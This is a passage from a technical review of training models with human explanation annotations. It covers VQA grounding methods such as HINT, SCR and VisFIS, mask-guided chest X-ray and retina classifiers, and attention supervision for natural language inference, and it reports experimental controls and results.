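Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the missing control. They fine-tuned UpDn with HINT on the human attention maps and with SCR on the written explanations, then repeated both with irrelevant regions and with random ones. For irrelevant regions, they replaced each human score s with 1 − s, so the least important objects became the most important. For random regions, they drew each score uniformly between 0 and 1, either once or again for every pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. The models in the last column were trained on VQAv2, which has similar answer frequencies in training and testing.

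| Training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQA-CPv2, training | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human regions | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random regions | 48.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| HINT, random regions redrawn each pass | 48.1 | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human regions | 49.1 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 49.2 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
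| SCR, random regions | 49.1 | 70.0 | 61.4 |
| SCR, random regions redrawn each pass | 49.2 | 69.6 | 61.5 |

On the test set, the choice of regions changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while the gains over UpDn were about eight points for HINT and nine for SCR. Shrestha and colleagues compared accuracies on 5,000 random subsets of the test questions using Welch's t-test. Every version differed significantly from UpDn, but versions of the same method didn't differ significantly from each other (the smallest p-value was 0.3). A high p-value doesn't prove that two methods are equally good, but a difference of 0.2 points could hardly account for a gain of eight.

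They also counted how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same question. Models trained on human regions matched those trained on irrelevant or random ones on about 90% of questions, and matched UpDn on about 84% to 86%. Two models trained on different kinds of random regions matched on about 97%. Human regions therefore changed some answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out in overall accuracy.

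HINT's loss shows what training on redrawn regions can do. If the target order of two objects is random on every pass, the network will have them in the wrong order half the time. The expected loss for the pair is then

$$\tfrac12\,|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r|$$

whichever object the network ranks higher. No ranking can reduce this loss, but making the objects more equal in influence can. The explanation loss has become a general penalty on differences in sensitivity, with no information about where to look.

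### Why the gains look like forgetting

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that HINT and SCR improve accuracy by stopping the network from relying on the answer frequencies it learned in training. Suppose that 80% of the answers to some type of yes/no question are "no" in training and 80% are "yes" in testing. A model that always answers "no" scores 80% in training and 20% in testing. If it answers at random instead, it scores 50% on both. Its test accuracy rises by 30 points, although it never uses the images. On new data where 80% of the answers are still "no", the same change would lower its accuracy by 30 points.

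The results follow this pattern. Accuracy rose on VQA-CPv2's test set but fell by 8 to 14 points on its training set and by 3 to 5 points on VQAv2's validation set. HINT's original results included a small gain on VQAv2, from 62.85% to 63.38%, which seems to conflict with this. Shrestha and colleagues found that the gain depended on fine-tuning with the whole training set. When they used only the questions with human maps, as in the VQA-CPv2 experiments, accuracy on VQAv2 fell steadily throughout fine-tuning.

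Lower training accuracy alone would not establish forgetting, because a model that stopped using a spurious feature for good reasons would also lose accuracy wherever that feature still predicted the answer. But random regions can't teach a model to look at the right object, and they produced the same test gain with a similar drop in training accuracy.

If forgetting is the cause, a method with no explanations should work equally well. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by adding a second target of zero for every answer, including the correct one:

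$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(p, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. This regulariser raised test accuracy to 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, a result between those for HINT and SCR. It gave 48.2% when applied to all of them. Training accuracy fell to 78.0% and 75.7% respectively, and accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 62.6% and 62.4%, which were smaller drops than with HINT or SCR.

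The formula alone does not explain why this works. If an answer is correct with probability q for a given question and image, the score that minimises the expected loss is

$$p = \frac{q}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.4 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.1. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the top answer stays the same. But the top answer changed for many questions, so the effect probably comes from how brief fine-tuning disturbs the network before it reaches this minimum, which fits forgetting better than learning a new rule.

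The breakdown by type of question also points to answer frequencies.

| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human regions | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, random regions | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human regions | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, random regions | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Zero targets for 1% of questions | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

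Almost all of the improvement is on yes/no questions, where "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in testing. Counting questions, which require the model to find every relevant object, hardly improved. SCR's overall score was the same with human and random regions, but with human regions it scored 2.9 points higher on "other" questions and 4.4 points lower on yes/no questions. The content of the regions may have helped slightly where there was less to gain from forgetting, although the significance tests did not separate the question types.

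Shrestha and colleagues also checked which objects the models used. They counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the object that influenced it most was among the three that mattered most to people. With human regions, 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded. These shares were higher than with irrelevant or random regions, so human regions moved the gradients towards what people had marked, but this did not raise accuracy. Rank correlations with the human scores were less consistent. HINT's was highest with human regions (0.102), but SCR's was higher with irrelevant regions (0.058) than with human ones (0.034).

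Teney and colleagues, three of whom also carried out the random-region study, found that the problem extended to most methods designed for this dataset. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers had used the test set to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. Those choices greatly affect results on yes/no and number questions, and they can favour whichever version best reverses the training frequencies. They built simple baselines with no practical use to show how far this could go. One of these, which draws answers at random from the inverted training frequencies, beat the best published methods on some types of question.

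### VisFIS: training on what remains when objects are removed

The random-region control tests a particular loss, and a different loss might make better use of the same regions. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, combined the ordinary task loss with four objectives. Let e mark the important objects in an image x and let u mark the rest. To remove an object, they replace all its numbers with −1. Then x_e is the image with only the important objects left, x_u is the image with only the unimportant ones, f is the model's distribution over answers, and ẽ is the model's attribution scores. The loss is

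$$\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2\,\text{CE}\big(f(x_e),y\big) + \lambda_3\,\text{KL}\big(U,f(x_u)\big) - \lambda_4\cos(e,\tilde e) + \lambda_5\lVert\tilde e_u\rVert_1$$

The sufficiency term is the cross-entropy of the correct answer when only the important objects remain. For the banana question, the model has to answer from the banana alone. The uncertainty term applies when only the unimportant objects remain. It measures how far the model's distribution is from U, which gives every answer the same probability, so it penalises a model that still confidently answers "yellow" without the banana.

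The other two terms use attribution scores, which in the final version are gradients. The alignment term rewards scores that are proportional to the importance scores from the annotations. The invariance term pushes the scores of unimportant objects towards zero, like the gradient penalty of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez.

HINT and SCR constrain only gradients. The sufficiency and uncertainty terms remove whole objects and constrain the resulting answer, so a network can't satisfy them just by shrinking its gradients at the training images.

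Ying and colleagues used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with exact outlines of the objects each question is about. GQA pairs photographs with automatically generated questions and also identifies the relevant objects. Only VQA-HAT uses regions that people chose, and these come from the same sharpening task as HINT's data. For each dataset, they grouped questions by their opening words and put 80% of each group in either the unshifted or the shifted data and 20% in the other. They chose settings on unshifted data, which avoids the main problem with earlier work on VQA-CP.

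| Training of UpDn | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Labels, with random objects removed | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT's loss | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| SCR's loss | 37.31 | 31.61 | 28.26 |
| VisFIS | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS with random regions | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

VisFIS had the highest accuracy on all three, and replacing its regions with random ones removed the whole gain. VisFIS also improved accuracy on unshifted data, from 71.37% to 72.82% on CLEVR-XAI. If it had worked by making the model forget answer frequencies, that accuracy should have fallen. HINT and SCR gained at most 1.2 points on shifted data and sometimes lost accuracy. Their much larger gains on VQA-CPv2 probably depended on that dataset's more extreme shift and on tuning with the test set.

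The 10.5-point gap between relevant and random regions on CLEVR-XAI overstates how much the relevant regions contributed, because the random ones did harm. The sufficiency term causes most of that harm. With random regions, it often removes the object the question is about but still trains the model to give the correct answer. The question is then the best remaining clue, so training encourages the model to rely on answer frequencies. A fairer comparison is with the model trained with random objects removed, which VisFIS beats by 4.7 points. On VQA-HAT, the only dataset with regions chosen by people, this difference is 1.9 points.

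The gains were also smaller on other data splits and with another network. Ying and colleagues split CLEVR-XAI into ordinary and shifted data three more times, and VisFIS beat training with labels alone by 2.4 to 3.4 points, compared with 7.0 on the original split. With LXMERT, a larger network pretrained on images and text, VisFIS raised accuracy on the shifted data from 73.76% to 74.83%, while random regions lowered it to 71.81%.

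Two further experiments on CLEVR-XAI indicate which objectives depend on the right regions. UpDn trained with one objective at a time in the first, and with all four in the second, where one of the four used random regions. Both columns give accuracy on shifted data.

| Objective | This objective alone | All four, with random regions for this one |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40.91 | 36.70 |
| Uncertainty | 38.34 | 41.87 |
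| Alignment | 41.61 | 39.58 |
| Invariance | 38.88 | 44.20 |

With the right regions for all four terms, accuracy was 43.78%. Using random regions for sufficiency removed the entire gain, and using them for alignment removed more than half of it. Using them for invariance made no meaningful difference, so this term seems to act as a regulariser whatever regions it receives. Alignment also constrains attributions, but the choice of regions did matter there. When used alone, alignment performed much better than HINT's loss, although both reward agreement with the same regions. One difference is that alignment used expected gradients, which average the gradient over many points between the image and other training images, while HINT, like the ranking loss, used the gradient only at the image itself.

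### Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness in VisFIS

VisFIS improved accuracy at least partly because of what the regions contained. It is less clear whether the model's answers were then based on those regions. Ying and colleagues tested this by removing objects from new CLEVR-XAI images.

| Measure | Labels only | Random objects removed | VisFIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with only the important objects | 48.82 | 73.59 | 76.65 |
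| Same answer after adding unimportant objects | 77.89 | 92.59 | 91.72 |
| Average confidence with only unimportant objects (lower is better) | 55.17 | 60.93 | 43.64 |

VisFIS did better than training on labels alone on every measure. But removing random objects in training, which gets the model used to incomplete images, also produced most of the improvement on the first measure and all of it on the second. The relevant regions made a clear difference only on the third measure, and even there the model's average confidence was 44% when everything relevant was missing.

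Plausibility, however, was lower for VisFIS, the most accurate model, even though its loss includes a term that rewards agreement with the marked regions. The average rank correlation between the attributions and those regions, multiplied by 100, was 22.67 for VisFIS and 28.82 for the model trained on labels. The attributions came from a non-guided method that scores each object by removing all the others, whereas VisFIS trains gradients.

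Training with random objects removed lowered plausibility to 17.32, and training on the sufficiency objective lowered it to 16.27. Part of this fall may come from the measure itself, because models often trained on incomplete images may respond differently to an image with one object, even if they use full images in much the same way as before. Alignment alone raised plausibility to 37.20 but gave lower accuracy than VisFIS. Across all UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

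The relationship between plausibility and accuracy was much stronger for individual answers when the explanations were faithful. Ying and colleagues graded the faithfulness of explanations for 4 million predictions by removing or keeping the objects each explanation ranked highest, using ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures. Among the most faithful explanations, accuracy rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

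We would expect this if correct answers usually depend on the relevant objects, since only faithful explanations show which objects a model used. Ying and colleagues suggest that VisFIS works by making faithful explanations more plausible, but note that the trends may not be causal. For instance, an easy question could lead to both a correct answer and a plausible explanation. Training on regions also didn't generally make explanations more faithful. Models that scored better on one of the two faithfulness measures tended to score worse on the other, whether or not they were trained on regions.

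The researchers then asked whether right-reason measures, like those in the last table, could predict which models would do well on shifted data. They fitted a formula to 90 models, tested it on 10 others, and repeated this with different selections. Accuracy on ordinary data had an average correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding the right-reason measures reduced this to 0.852. By themselves, the measures had correlations of 0.333 for important objects, 0.157 for added objects and 0.021 for unimportant objects. The measures may still describe what a model relies on, but ordinary accuracy is a better predictor of accuracy under this kind of shift.

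### Marked regions that do not contain the right object

All these methods assume that the marked objects contain the information needed to answer the question. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that this was often false. If the question is what a cow is doing and the object detector has missed the cow or described it as another animal, no explanation loss can teach the model to use the cow. In the paper's GQA experiments, only 30% of training questions came with all the relevant information. Researchers usually match marked regions to detected objects by position alone. This gave an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, but only 2.6 remained after Reich and Schultz checked what the objects were.

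To correct the data, they described each object by its name, attributes and position. During training, they corrected any relevant object that the detector had got wrong and added any it had missed. They left the test images as the detector described them, but also reported accuracy on the questions for which the detector had found every relevant object. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on those questions in shifted GQA data.

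| Explanation loss | Detector's objects, matched by position | Corrected objects, matched by position | Corrected objects, matched by position and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 62.54 | 62.54 |
| HINT | 54.83 | 63.43 | 64.17 |
| SCR | 56.13 | 63.92 | 64.34 |
| Attention alignment | 55.25 | 63.99 | 66.17 |
| VisFIS | 57.60 | 66.40 | 68.84 |

Correcting the objects helped even without an explanation loss, and it made every explanation loss more useful. VisFIS beat the model trained without an explanation loss by 1.7 points on the original data and by 6.3 points on the corrected data. Attention alignment, which had failed in the HINT experiments, scored slightly below that model on the original data but 3.6 points above it on the corrected data.

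Reich and Schultz did not train on random regions, so regularisation could explain some of these gains. The last two columns are a partial control, because their models were trained on the same images and differed only in which objects were marked as relevant. More accurate marks raised accuracy by 2.4 points for VisFIS and 2.2 for attention alignment, but by less than a point for HINT and SCR. With corrected data, VisFIS raised LXMERT's accuracy from 69.90% to 72.73%, while HINT lowered it to 67.66%.

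The corrections did not consistently help on VQA-HAT, where the image annotations cover only 80 kinds of object and the questions often require common sense. On the shifted questions with complete information, VisFIS raised the share of questions for which the model relied on the relevant objects from 8.37% to 18.73%. Accuracy rose only from 28.56% to 28.62%.

Models also often answer correctly without relying on the relevant objects. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) sorted answers by whether they were correct and whether the model had relied on relevant objects. On VQA-CPv2, a dataset meant to require models to use the image, UpDn answered 14% of test questions correctly while relying on relevant objects and 36% correctly without doing so. LXMERT's figures were 11% and 40%.

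Reich and Schultz then built a test that is harder to pass this way. They kept a GQA question but changed the description of the relevant object, for example from a cat to a dog, and changed the correct answer to match. This is the image equivalent of replacing "hate" with "love" in a film review. UpDn answered 40.09% of the original questions correctly but only 16.27% of the altered ones. After training on corrected objects, it answered 64.36% of the altered questions correctly and gave correct answers without good grounding on only 2.94%. This training used no explanation loss. Instead, the human annotations improved the model's inputs by making the objects relevant to each question accurate enough to learn from.

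## Chest X-rays: better generalisation without better attribution

A network that reads chest X-rays can score well by recognising which hospital an image came from, if one hospital in its training data has many more sick patients than another. Researchers often check for this problem with attribution maps, which may suggest, for example, that a network uses the patient's shoulder to diagnose a heart condition. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether attribution maps are a sound way to diagnose poor generalisation. If they are, training a network to use only the relevant part of the image should improve both its attribution maps and its accuracy on shifted data.

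### Reversing the link between disease and source

For the first task, detecting an enlarged heart, Viviano and colleagues combined X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). PadChest supplied 90% of the images with an enlarged heart in the training set, but 10% in the validation and test sets. Each set had equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and equal numbers of images from each source, so the healthy images had the opposite split.

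The second task was detecting pneumonia. The spurious feature was the camera view, which is whether the X-rays pass through the patient from front to back or back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images had one view, and in validation and testing 90% had the other.

AUC here is the probability that the network ranks a diseased image above a healthy one, so a value below the chance level of 0.5 means that it tends to rank healthy patients higher. Consider a network that uses only the view, and assume that the healthy images again have the opposite split. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

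$$\text{training: } 0.9\times0.9+\tfrac12(2\times0.9\times0.1)=0.90,\qquad \text{test: } 0.1\times0.1+\tfrac12(2\times0.9\times0.1)=0.10$$

The pneumonia images came with boxes experts had drawn around the signs of disease. For the heart task, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because the two sources differed visibly in areas far from the lungs. Attribution inside the circle therefore doesn't show that a network is using the heart.

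To score an attribution map, Viviano and colleagues compared its k highest-scoring pixels with the mask, where k is the number of pixels in the mask. Overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the sets share s pixels, the overlap is s/(2k − s), so a map with half of its top pixels inside the mask scores 0.33. Random pixels score about 0.05 when the mask covers a tenth of the image and 0.33 when it covers half, so scores for the boxes and the circle are not comparable.

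The chest X-ray experiments used three attribution methods. The first was the input gradient. The second, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. The third, occlusion, blanks out one square of the image at a time and measures how much the output changes.

### Training with masks

Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, had introduced a penalty on gradients outside the mask. With m equal to 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ as the network's scores for "diseased" and "healthy", the version that Viviano and colleagues used is

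$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradMask}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\Big\lVert \frac{\partial\,|\hat y_1-\hat y_0|}{\partial x}\cdot(1-m)\Big\rVert_2$$

A pixel that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the decision, and the penalty does not apply to it. Simpson and colleagues trained on 64 or 128 scans per task. Average test AUC rose on three tasks, by at most 0.027, and fell from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumours. They did not measure overlap with the masks.

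Viviano and colleagues' own method, ActDiff, does not use attributions at all. It makes a copy of each image in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order, passes both versions through the network, and penalises the distance between their internal representations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ActDiff}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\rVert_2$$

Here o is the representation near the end of the network, after the network has averaged its features over all positions in the image. If the penalty is zero, shuffling the background does not change o. The network can then use only those properties of the background that shuffling preserves, such as its average brightness.

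A related adversarial method trains a second network to tell the two representations apart, while the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable. The simplest method trains only on images with shuffled backgrounds and tests on ordinary ones. Viviano and colleagues also included the gradient penalty of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez. They trained the same 18-layer network ten times with each method.

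### Synthetic images and real X-rays

In the synthetic task, the network had to classify images by whether they contained one cross or two. In training, the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners also gave the answer, but the corners were swapped in testing. The network trained only on labels learned to use the box, and its AUC fell to about 0. ActDiff solved the task. GradMask and the gradient penalty trained unstably but kept the network from depending on the box. Across all training runs, higher overlap went with higher AUC.

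Networks trained only on masked images were an exception even here, generalising well although their attribution maps still highlighted the box. Their training images never contained an intact box, so they could not have learned to associate it with an answer.

The link between overlap and accuracy did not hold on real X-rays. The table shows average AUC, with overlap measured by integrated gradients. The "no link" columns come from separate experiments in which neither hospital nor view was related to disease.

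| Training | Heart, reversed: AUC | Overlap | Heart, no link: AUC | Pneumonia, reversed: AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia, no link: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
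| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

When the link between X-ray view and pneumonia was reversed at test time, the network trained only on labels had an AUC of 0.20, close to the 0.10 of a network that uses only the view. ActDiff improved AUC the most, but its attributions overlapped less with the expert boxes under all three attribution methods. GradMask had the highest or joint highest overlap under all three, but its AUC was no better than chance.

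The GradMask result is harder to interpret than it first appears. The AUC rose substantially, from 0.20 to 0.49, which could come from a network that uses both the view and real signs of pneumonia when the two favour opposite predictions. Attribution and generalisation both improved, but not enough to make the classifier useful.

On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask raised overlap considerably and raised AUC by 0.03 and 0.04 respectively. Both AUC gains are smaller than the standard deviation of 0.05 between runs of the network trained on labels. Training on masked images gave the highest AUC, but with a standard deviation of 0.09. It raised overlap under one attribution method and lowered it slightly under the other two.

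When hospital and view had no link to disease, the masks barely helped and sometimes did serious harm. ActDiff's AUC on the heart task fell from 0.93 to 0.63, and its results varied widely between runs. On the pneumonia task, three of the five methods lost between 0.11 and 0.26 AUC. When there is no shortcut to remove, discouraging a network from using the rest of the image may only deprive it of useful evidence.

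### Did the masks cause the gain?

Viviano and colleagues first tuned λ between 0.0001 and 10. To find out why ActDiff did harm when there was no shift, they repeated the search and allowed much smaller values. On pneumonia with the view reversed, the new search gave a λ of about 10⁻¹² and an AUC of 0.71, slightly higher than the earlier 0.68 with a λ of 1.6.

At that weight, the ActDiff term would have to be about a trillion times larger than the classification loss to contribute equally to the total loss. Viviano and colleagues suggest that even tiny weights have a strong effect because the boxes are small, but a weight this small seems unlikely to matter. The experiment is in effect a control with the explanation loss switched off, and the gain remained.

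The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may be responsible. It was about 0.00002 in this run and 0.01 for the network trained on labels. The other methods fit this account. The gradient penalty, with a negligible weight of 0.0001, had the same learning rate as the network trained on labels and almost the same AUC. (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez usually needed a weight of about 1,000, so this run barely tested their penalty.) GradMask also had a learning rate of 0.01 but a substantial weight of 6.57, so its rise from 0.20 to 0.49 more likely came from the masks.

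ActDiff's result also depended on the validation data. Viviano and colleagues first used validation images with the reversed link to choose the settings and the checkpoint to keep. They then repeated the experiment with validation images skewed in the same way as the training images, using the same learning rates and setting λ to 1. ActDiff's AUC on pneumonia fell to 0.33, below the 0.37 of the network trained on labels. Since ActDiff's λ had changed only from 1.6 to 1, most of the drop probably came from keeping a different checkpoint.

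One possible explanation is that a barely trained network ranks one view above the other more or less by chance. Validating on reversed images would then favour points in training when the network happens to prefer the view that goes with pneumonia in the test set. This could also explain why ActDiff did better with the view reversed (0.68) than with no link at all (0.60), which would be strange if it had learned to rely on the signs of disease. Computing the AUC separately for each view would show whether this explanation is right, because the view cannot help rank images that share it.

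The heart results were stronger. With the skewed validation images, training on masked images reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for labels only. But none of these experiments used random masks, so they don't show whether the circle's position mattered.

### Why overlap and accuracy can come apart

Viviano and colleagues think their networks kept attributing importance to areas outside the mask because convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image. A filter that has learned a pattern inside the mask therefore also responds to similar patterns elsewhere. This explanation fits the networks trained only on masked images, since nothing in their training discouraged responses to an intact background. It would explain why they highlighted the box in the synthetic task, and perhaps why they scored only 0.50 on ordinary pneumonia images where pneumonia was not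 linked to view.

The explanation fits ActDiff less well. Suppose a filter responds to a texture that occurs in both the lungs and the shoulder. Shuffling the background destroys the texture in the shoulder, which changes the filter's average response and raises the loss. An effective ActDiff penalty should therefore suppress such filters. The penalty was too weak to do this in the run with a λ of 10⁻¹², but a penalty that weak also means the masks can't explain the gain.

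A spurious feature can also lie inside the mask. Hospital and view affect the whole image, so a network could have perfect overlap with the mask and still use the wrong evidence. Masks similarly failed to separate colour from shape in Rieger and colleagues' coloured digits. The feature may even be invisible to humans, like the cues that networks can use to predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray (Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers, 2025, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*).

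Another possibility is that attribution maps are poor measures of reliance. A flaw in gradients cannot fully explain the result, because ActDiff's overlap also fell, from 0.08 to 0.04, when measured by occlusion, which changes the image itself. But occlusion's blank squares look unnatural, and removing one square at a time may barely affect a network that uses the brightness of the whole image. Overlap was also only 0.10 for the network that reached 0.76 with no link to view, which leaves little room to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

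Better attribution maps might not restore the link. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images without masks and tested them on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each disease a network reported, they measured how concentrated its attributions were on the chest. They then calculated the probability that a correct report scored higher on this measure than a false alarm.

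For their convolutional network, this probability was 0.484 on NIH images, slightly worse than chance, and 0.618 on the Hanoi images, using Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from the network's last layer of image features. The network's confidence did better on both, at 0.646 and 0.685. Much of the difference between hospitals probably came from which diseases the network reported at each. Two other attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, showed the same change between hospitals, though LIME's scores for individual reports agreed only weakly with the others'.

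Chapagai and colleagues note that when a network confidently reports a disease the patient doesn't have, it has found strong evidence for the disease in the chest, just as it does when its report is correct. So even a map that faithfully showed where the network found its evidence might not reveal the error.

Viviano and colleagues are cautious about how far their results extend because they used small datasets and large artificial shifts. Their experiments show that a network can generalise better while its overlap gets worse, but are much weaker evidence that training on masks caused the improvement.

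### Later studies with medical masks

More recent studies have also measured accuracy and attribution together, mostly without a shift. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained four networks to recognise 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays, penalising Grad-CAM scores outside the radiologists' boxes for each abnormality. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, used lung masks instead of boxes. Their classifier learned to produce heatmaps that a second network could not distinguish from the real masks. In the table, F1 combines the share of predicted findings that are correct with the share of true findings that the network detects.

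| Study | Network | F1, labels only → with masks | Share of attribution inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and Dubey | EfficientNet-B1 | 0.690 → 0.692 | 0.140 → 0.625 |
| Faruqui and Dubey | ViT-B/16 | 0.617 → 0.654 | 0.052 → 0.551 |
| Faruqui and Dubey | ViT-B/32 | 0.632 → 0.618 | 0.060 → 0.403 |
| Faruqui and Dubey | Swin-B | 0.683 → 0.699 | 0.095 → 0.570 |
| Batchuluun and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | 0.898 → 0.926 | 0.675 → 0.730 |

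Larger shifts in attribution did not reliably bring larger gains in accuracy. In Faruqui and Dubey's study, EfficientNet-B1 more than quadrupled its share of attribution inside the boxes with almost no change in F1. They trained each network only once per setting. They also used Grad-CAM for both the loss and the evaluation, so the rise in attribution shows mainly that the optimisation worked. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with 224 networks, in which a stronger explanation loss concentrated the heatmaps further inside the boxes. Median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean fell slightly and results varied more.

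Batchuluun and colleagues found that both measures improved in all nine networks they tested, but they had no random-mask control. They also enlarged the smaller classes with altered copies of images before dividing the data, so versions of the same X-ray may have been in both the training and test sets. None of these chest studies show whether masks help at a new hospital, because they all tested on images from the same source as the training data.

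The most thorough test of reliance comes from photographs of the retina. In *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026) trained a network to detect four kinds of lesion, with a separate attention map for each, and compared four runs with a mask loss to four without. The loss raised the share of attention inside the retina to about 0.99, from between 0.69 and 0.84 without it. Detection improved only slightly, with mean average precision rising from 0.779 to 0.792 on the DDR dataset and from 0.855 to 0.878 on TJDR.

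They also deleted the pixels that received the most attention. For every lesion in both datasets, the predicted probability of the lesion fell further in the networks trained with masks, though the difference was significant in only five of the eight cases. This is good evidence that the maps became more faithful, but weaker evidence that the decisions changed, because each network's own map determined which pixels were deleted. The mask loss may have moved attention onto evidence that the network was already using.

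Alghamdi and colleagues interpret this similarly. Their network mixes information from the whole image into every position, so without the mask loss it can pick up evidence of a lesion at a position far from the lesion. They conclude that the classification loss trains the prediction and the mask loss trains the explanation.

Accurate attention did not guarantee accurate detection either. For microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels, the attention maps ranked lesion pixels above the rest of the retina almost equally well on DDR and TJDR, with scores of 0.952 and 0.949. But the AUC for detecting microaneurysms was only 0.58 on DDR, compared with 0.91 on TJDR. Nearly all the DDR images without microaneurysms contained haemorrhages, many of which were small red spots that look just like microaneurysms.

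## Highlighted words: models that match the human marks without relying on them

By 2022, several research groups had reported that text classifiers did better on data from new sources when training pushed their attention towards words that people had marked. The usual explanation was that the classifiers relied more on those words. The main evidence for this was their attention to the marked words, which the explanation loss had trained them to increase.

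The classifiers in these experiments are transformers. Each layer of a transformer updates the numbers that represent each word by adding a weighted average of information from all the words. The weights in that average are called attention weights, and they sum to 1. Each layer also updates a marker at the start of the text in this way, and the classifier predicts the label from the marker's final numbers. Top-layer attention means the weights given to the words when the last layer updates this marker.

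### Better accuracy on new data

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained the attention of BERT, a pretrained transformer, on the e-SNLI explanations. They first converted each explanation into targets for single words. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the annotator wrote "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". Apart from common words such as "a", the explanation shares "dog", "swims" and "sleeping" with the pair. "Dog" occurs in both sentences, so four words in the pair get a target of 0.25 each and the others get 0.

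Each layer has several heads, which compute attention in parallel with different weights. If a_hi is the top-layer attention of head h to word i, d_i is the word's target and H is the number of heads in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i (a_{hi}-d_i)^2$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly over the 13 words adds about 0.17 to the double sum, while one that matches the targets adds nothing. Training only three of the twelve heads worked best.

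Over 25 runs, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points on SNLI and by 0.8 to 1.6 points on four of five harder or unfamiliar test sets. The gains are small, but Camburu and colleagues' joint model, which learned to write the same explanations, had not improved on SNLI. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within each sentence, SNLI accuracy fell to 89.50%, slightly below that of a model trained on labels alone, so the gain depended on which words the targets marked.

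They conclude that their model attends to the words people consider important. With all twelve heads in training, the share of top-layer attention on nouns rose from 28.1% to 54.3%, and the share on punctuation fell from 14.2% to 0.9%. The loss directly rewards this shift, so the shift is weak evidence that what the model relies on has changed. Better evidence comes from the layer below, which the loss did not target, where the share of attention on the premise rose from 31.1% to 54.2%. A classifier that relies on SNLI's spurious features can ignore the premise, so this rise may reflect a real change, but it concerns the whole premise and not the marked words.

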